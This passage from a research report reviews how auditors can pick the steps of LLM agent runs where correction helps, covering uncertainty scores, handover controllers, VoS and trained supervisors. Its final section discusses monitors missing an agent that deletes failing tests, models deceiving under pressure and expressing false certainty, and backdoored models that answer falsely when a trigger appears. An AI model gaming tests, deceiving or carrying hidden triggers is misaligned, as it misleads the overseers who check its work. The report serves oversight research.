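Some of the weakness may come from the measurements. Each benefit is measured from a single continuation, which can succeed or fail by luck, and this lowers the correlation that even an ideal score could reach. Restarting also changed results without any message. On ALFWorld, a monitor that only chose where to restart raised success by 4.6 points for Gemma and 9.4 for Qwen.

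The best step to correct also depends on the kind of correction. Results for the four kinds of message were moderately consistent on which failing runs could be saved, but their rankings of the steps within a run correlated at only 0.02 to 0.19. A step where the agent needs to reflect may differ from one where it needs a stronger model's help.

The first mistake is also not usually the step where help matters most. In AppWorld runs that Gemma failed but could have completed with help, a model judging the steps placed the first error in the last third of the run, but help was most useful in the middle. Correcting the agent at a step judged wrong even gained less than correcting it at a step judged right. This may be because an agent needs time to use advice, or because a visible error often follows from something the agent failed to look up earlier. An auditor may therefore need to read one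 part of the run to explain a failure, as in failure attribution, and another part to prevent it.

### Likely failures that nobody can prevent

Suppose two hospital robots each have an 80% chance of failing to deliver their parcels. One is heading for the wrong ward, and the other has dropped its parcel down a lift shaft. A score that predicts failure ranks them equally, but a person can help only the first.

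Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how common this is. They stopped agents partway through household tasks in ALFWorld and, from the same point, tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and giving up. When the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%.

Making the prediction more accurate does not solve this. *Calibration* adjusts a score so that, for example, 70% of the cases rated 0.7 fail. The usual methods change the numbers but not the order of the cases. For one confidence score, calibration cut the average error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions based on the score.

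Changing what the score predicts helped. Zhang and colleagues kept the same inputs and type of model but trained it to predict how well things would go if the expert took over. The average loss compared with the best choice in hindsight fell from 0.513 to 0.094. They also ran a live test on 300 new tasks, in which GPT-5.4 could take over from a much smaller model. A controller triggered by predicted failure handed over in 48% of tasks and succeeded in 37%, while one trained on the results of handing over handed over in 35% and succeeded in 45%. The gains were small on maths and general-knowledge questions, where the only help available was having the same model check its answer.

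Interrupting an agent also risks spoiling a run that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the change in the success rate as

change = f × r − (1 − f) × h

where f is the share of runs that fail without help, r the share of those that intervention saves, and h the share of successful runs that it ruins. In a trial on ALFWorld, f was 0.89, r about 0.12 and h about 0.56, so the formula predicts a gain of 4.5 percentage points. With the same r and h, an agent that failed only 40% of the time would lose 29 points. Their failure predictor had an AUROC of 0.94, yet acting on its warnings lowered one agent's success on a set of search questions by about 26 points. An auditor who only reads recordings cannot ruin a run, and a false alarm costs nothing but time.

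The correlation between a score and how much a step matters can even change sign. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured whether high token entropy marks the steps where extra computation, such as trying out several actions before choosing one, helps. The table gives the correlation between entropy and benefit for three models.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3.1 |
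|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts (FEVER) | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Search questions (HotpotQA) | −0.33 | +0.18 | −0.35 |
| Programming (APPS) | +0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| Shopping (WebShop) | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.29 |

Entropy can therefore mean different things even in language models that do the same task. Where entropy or a similar signal was strongly related to benefit, using it in the wrong direction lowered success by 23 to 37 points.

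The proposed explanation is that an agent can be uncertain for two reasons. It may have several good options, in which case trying them out helps, or it may lack the information to judge any of them, in which case more computation adds confusion. In a simplified model, the correlation between entropy and benefit is about

β − (α + β) × u

where β is the strength of the positive relation in states with several good options, α the strength of the negative relation in states with too little information, and u the share of states with too little information. If α and β are both 0.4, the correlation is +0.2 when u is 25% and −0.2 when u is 75%. A model that knows more about a subject has a lower u, so replacing one model with another can reverse the sign. An auditor would have to check the direction again for each new model and type of task.

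### Learning the ranking from measured outcomes

If no single score is reliable, an auditor can measure the benefit of correcting some runs and train a model to predict it for others. Li and colleagues did this in a system called VoS, short for Value of Steering. It estimates

V(t) = E[benefit of correcting the agent after step t | uncertainty scores]

from all 14 scores and the step number, without reading the text of the run. It then picks the step with the highest estimate and corrects the agent there if V(t) passes a threshold.

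The threshold limits how many successful runs the system disturbs. Li and colleagues took the highest estimate from each successful training run and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of these estimates, between 5% and 30%, exceeded it. For example, with 200 successful training runs and a limit of 10%, the highest estimates from 20 runs would exceed the threshold. New runs may differ from the training runs, so the share of successful runs disturbed may exceed the limit.

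The table gives the results when VoS chose a step after the run ended and when it had to decide during the run. AppWorld and ALFWorld figures are percentages of tasks completed, and WebShop figures are scores out of 100.

| Tasks | Agent | No correction | Chosen after the run | Chosen during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Gemma | 69.0 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld | Qwen | 65.5 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
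| ALFWorld | Gemma | 74.5 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 52.5 | 78.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop | Gemma | 66.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| WebShop | Qwen | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

VoS improved results in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. Nearly half of the total gain comes from the two settings that use Qwen on ALFWorld, and the other ten improved by an average of 4.9 points. VoS beat the best of five earlier uncertainty-based methods in 11 settings. Removing the limit on disturbing successful runs lowered the gain in nine of the 12.

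The choice of training data mattered as much as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. On completed AppWorld runs by Gemma, a version of VoS trained to predict failure reached only 69.3%, compared with 69.0% without corrections. A version trained to recognise incorrect steps reached 71.6%, and one trained on measured benefit reached 73.4%.

However, the measurements take a lot of computation, and Li and colleagues needed new ones for each set of tasks, each agent and each kind of correction. VoS also always learned from the same type of task it was tested on. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest this computation could be reduced. In one of their experiments, running only a quarter of the extra continuations, chosen where the model was most uncertain, kept 92% of the gain. Even so, such measurements suit a company that runs one agent on thousands of similar tasks better than an auditor who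 meets a new agent every month.

VoS also needs token probabilities. Using only the agent's stated confidence, it achieved at most about a third of its gain on AppWorld.

### A model that scores each state

Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a language model to read the run so far and judge how much the next action matters. The model, Qwen3-8B, supervised a search agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. It answers a yes-or-no question about whether the agent is in a critical state, and the score is

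P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Computing the score takes one forward pass, or about 0.3 seconds. If the score is high enough, the model reasons for about 30 seconds and then writes the agent a short note.

Training rests on measured changes in the outcome. At a selected state, the researchers generate four notes, let the agent finish twice with each and twice without any note, and calculate

q = average of |reward with a note − reward without one|

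over the four notes. Suppose the average reward is 0.5 without a note and 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 with the four notes. The differences are 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0.3, so q is 0.2. Because the formula ignores the sign, a note that does harm raises q as much as one that helps. The score therefore measures influence, like the gaps between action values earlier in the report, whereas VoS predicts benefit.

The model learns the order of states and not the value of q itself. For each pair of states from the same task, the training minimises

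−ln σ(z₁ − z₂)

where z₁ is the score, on a log-odds scale, of the state with the higher q, z₂ is that of the other state, and σ is the logistic function. If the two scores are equal, this loss is 0.69. If the model has the order right by a margin of 2, the loss is 0.13, and if it has the order wrong by the same margin, the loss is 2.13.

With so few continuations, q measures luck as well as influence. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of success in some state whatever the notes contain, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Averages over two continuations can still differ by chance, and the expected value of q is 0.375. A state where success is certain gets a q of 0. Training may therefore partly teach the model to pick states where the outcome is uncertain, even if the next action has no influence on it.

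On seven sets of questions, the agent scored 42.7 without supervision. Notes from the untrained model raised this by 1.84 points, and notes from the trained model raised it by 6.66, with an average of 0.93 notes per question. Because the same training taught the model when to intervene and what to write, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from better timing. There is some evidence that timing helped, since the gain per note was largest when the trained model intervened rarely. The total gain was 17.11 points when notes were given as often as possible.

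Training mattered more in a team of five agents, where the model reviewed the work one agent passed to the next. Reviewing every handover with the untrained model lowered the score by 7.14 points and more than doubled the number of turns. The trained model raised the score by 5.34 points.

The trained model could also supervise three models it hadn't seen in training, raising their scores by 5.92 to 15.78 points without being retrained. This suggests auditors could reuse one trained model across agents. However, all the tests involved searching for answers to questions, so they don't show whether the model could find the important steps in a programming task.

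### Harmful and hidden behavior

VoS learns from task success, as does Shen and colleagues' model, so neither is trained to flag a coding agent that passes by deleting a failing test. VoS would learn not to intervene in such a run, because no correction could raise the run's score. Shen and colleagues' model might rank the deletion highly, but its training would reward notes that encourage deleting the test.

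The agents in both studies are also far smaller than the leading models. Kaddour and colleagues tested larger ones, but only on predicting whether a task would succeed, not on identifying which steps an auditor should examine.

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence as a sign of deception. The study put open-weight models in situations with a motive to mislead, such as pressure from an employer. After each answer, the model rated how likely the answer was to be true and how firmly it could defend that answer. A separate model read the reasoning and the answer and judged whether the answer was deceptive.

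When the models had not been asked for a false answer, a low rating of their own answer's truth detected deception with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.72 to 0.83 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Token probabilities did worse for both models. The wording of the question also matters. When Qwen rated how firmly it could defend its answer, the AUROC was only 0.72 to 0.73. In another test, the researchers told Qwen to give false answers and express as much certainty as possible. Its average rating of how firmly it could defend them rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its rating of their truth stayed below 0.1.

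These tests ranked whole answers rather than the steps of an agent's run, and deception was common in them. The separate model judged between 22% and 57% of the two models' answers to be deceptive when the prompt simply asked for an answer. Suppose a score catches 80% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones. If half of all answers are deceptive, 80% of the flagged answers will be too. If only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, about one in 250 flagged answers will be. A rating for truth would also miss harm that involves no false claim, such as an agent that deletes a user's files and accurately reports having done so.

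Training can make confidence scores nearly useless for finding errors. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely when the prompt contained a certain trigger. For one version of Qwen2.5-72B, the trigger was the user giving a female name. The model's average truth rating for its false answers was 0.87, and none of the confidence scores separated them from its correct answers much better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. An auditor who ranked this model's answers by confidence would find the planted errors hardly any sooner than by checking at random.
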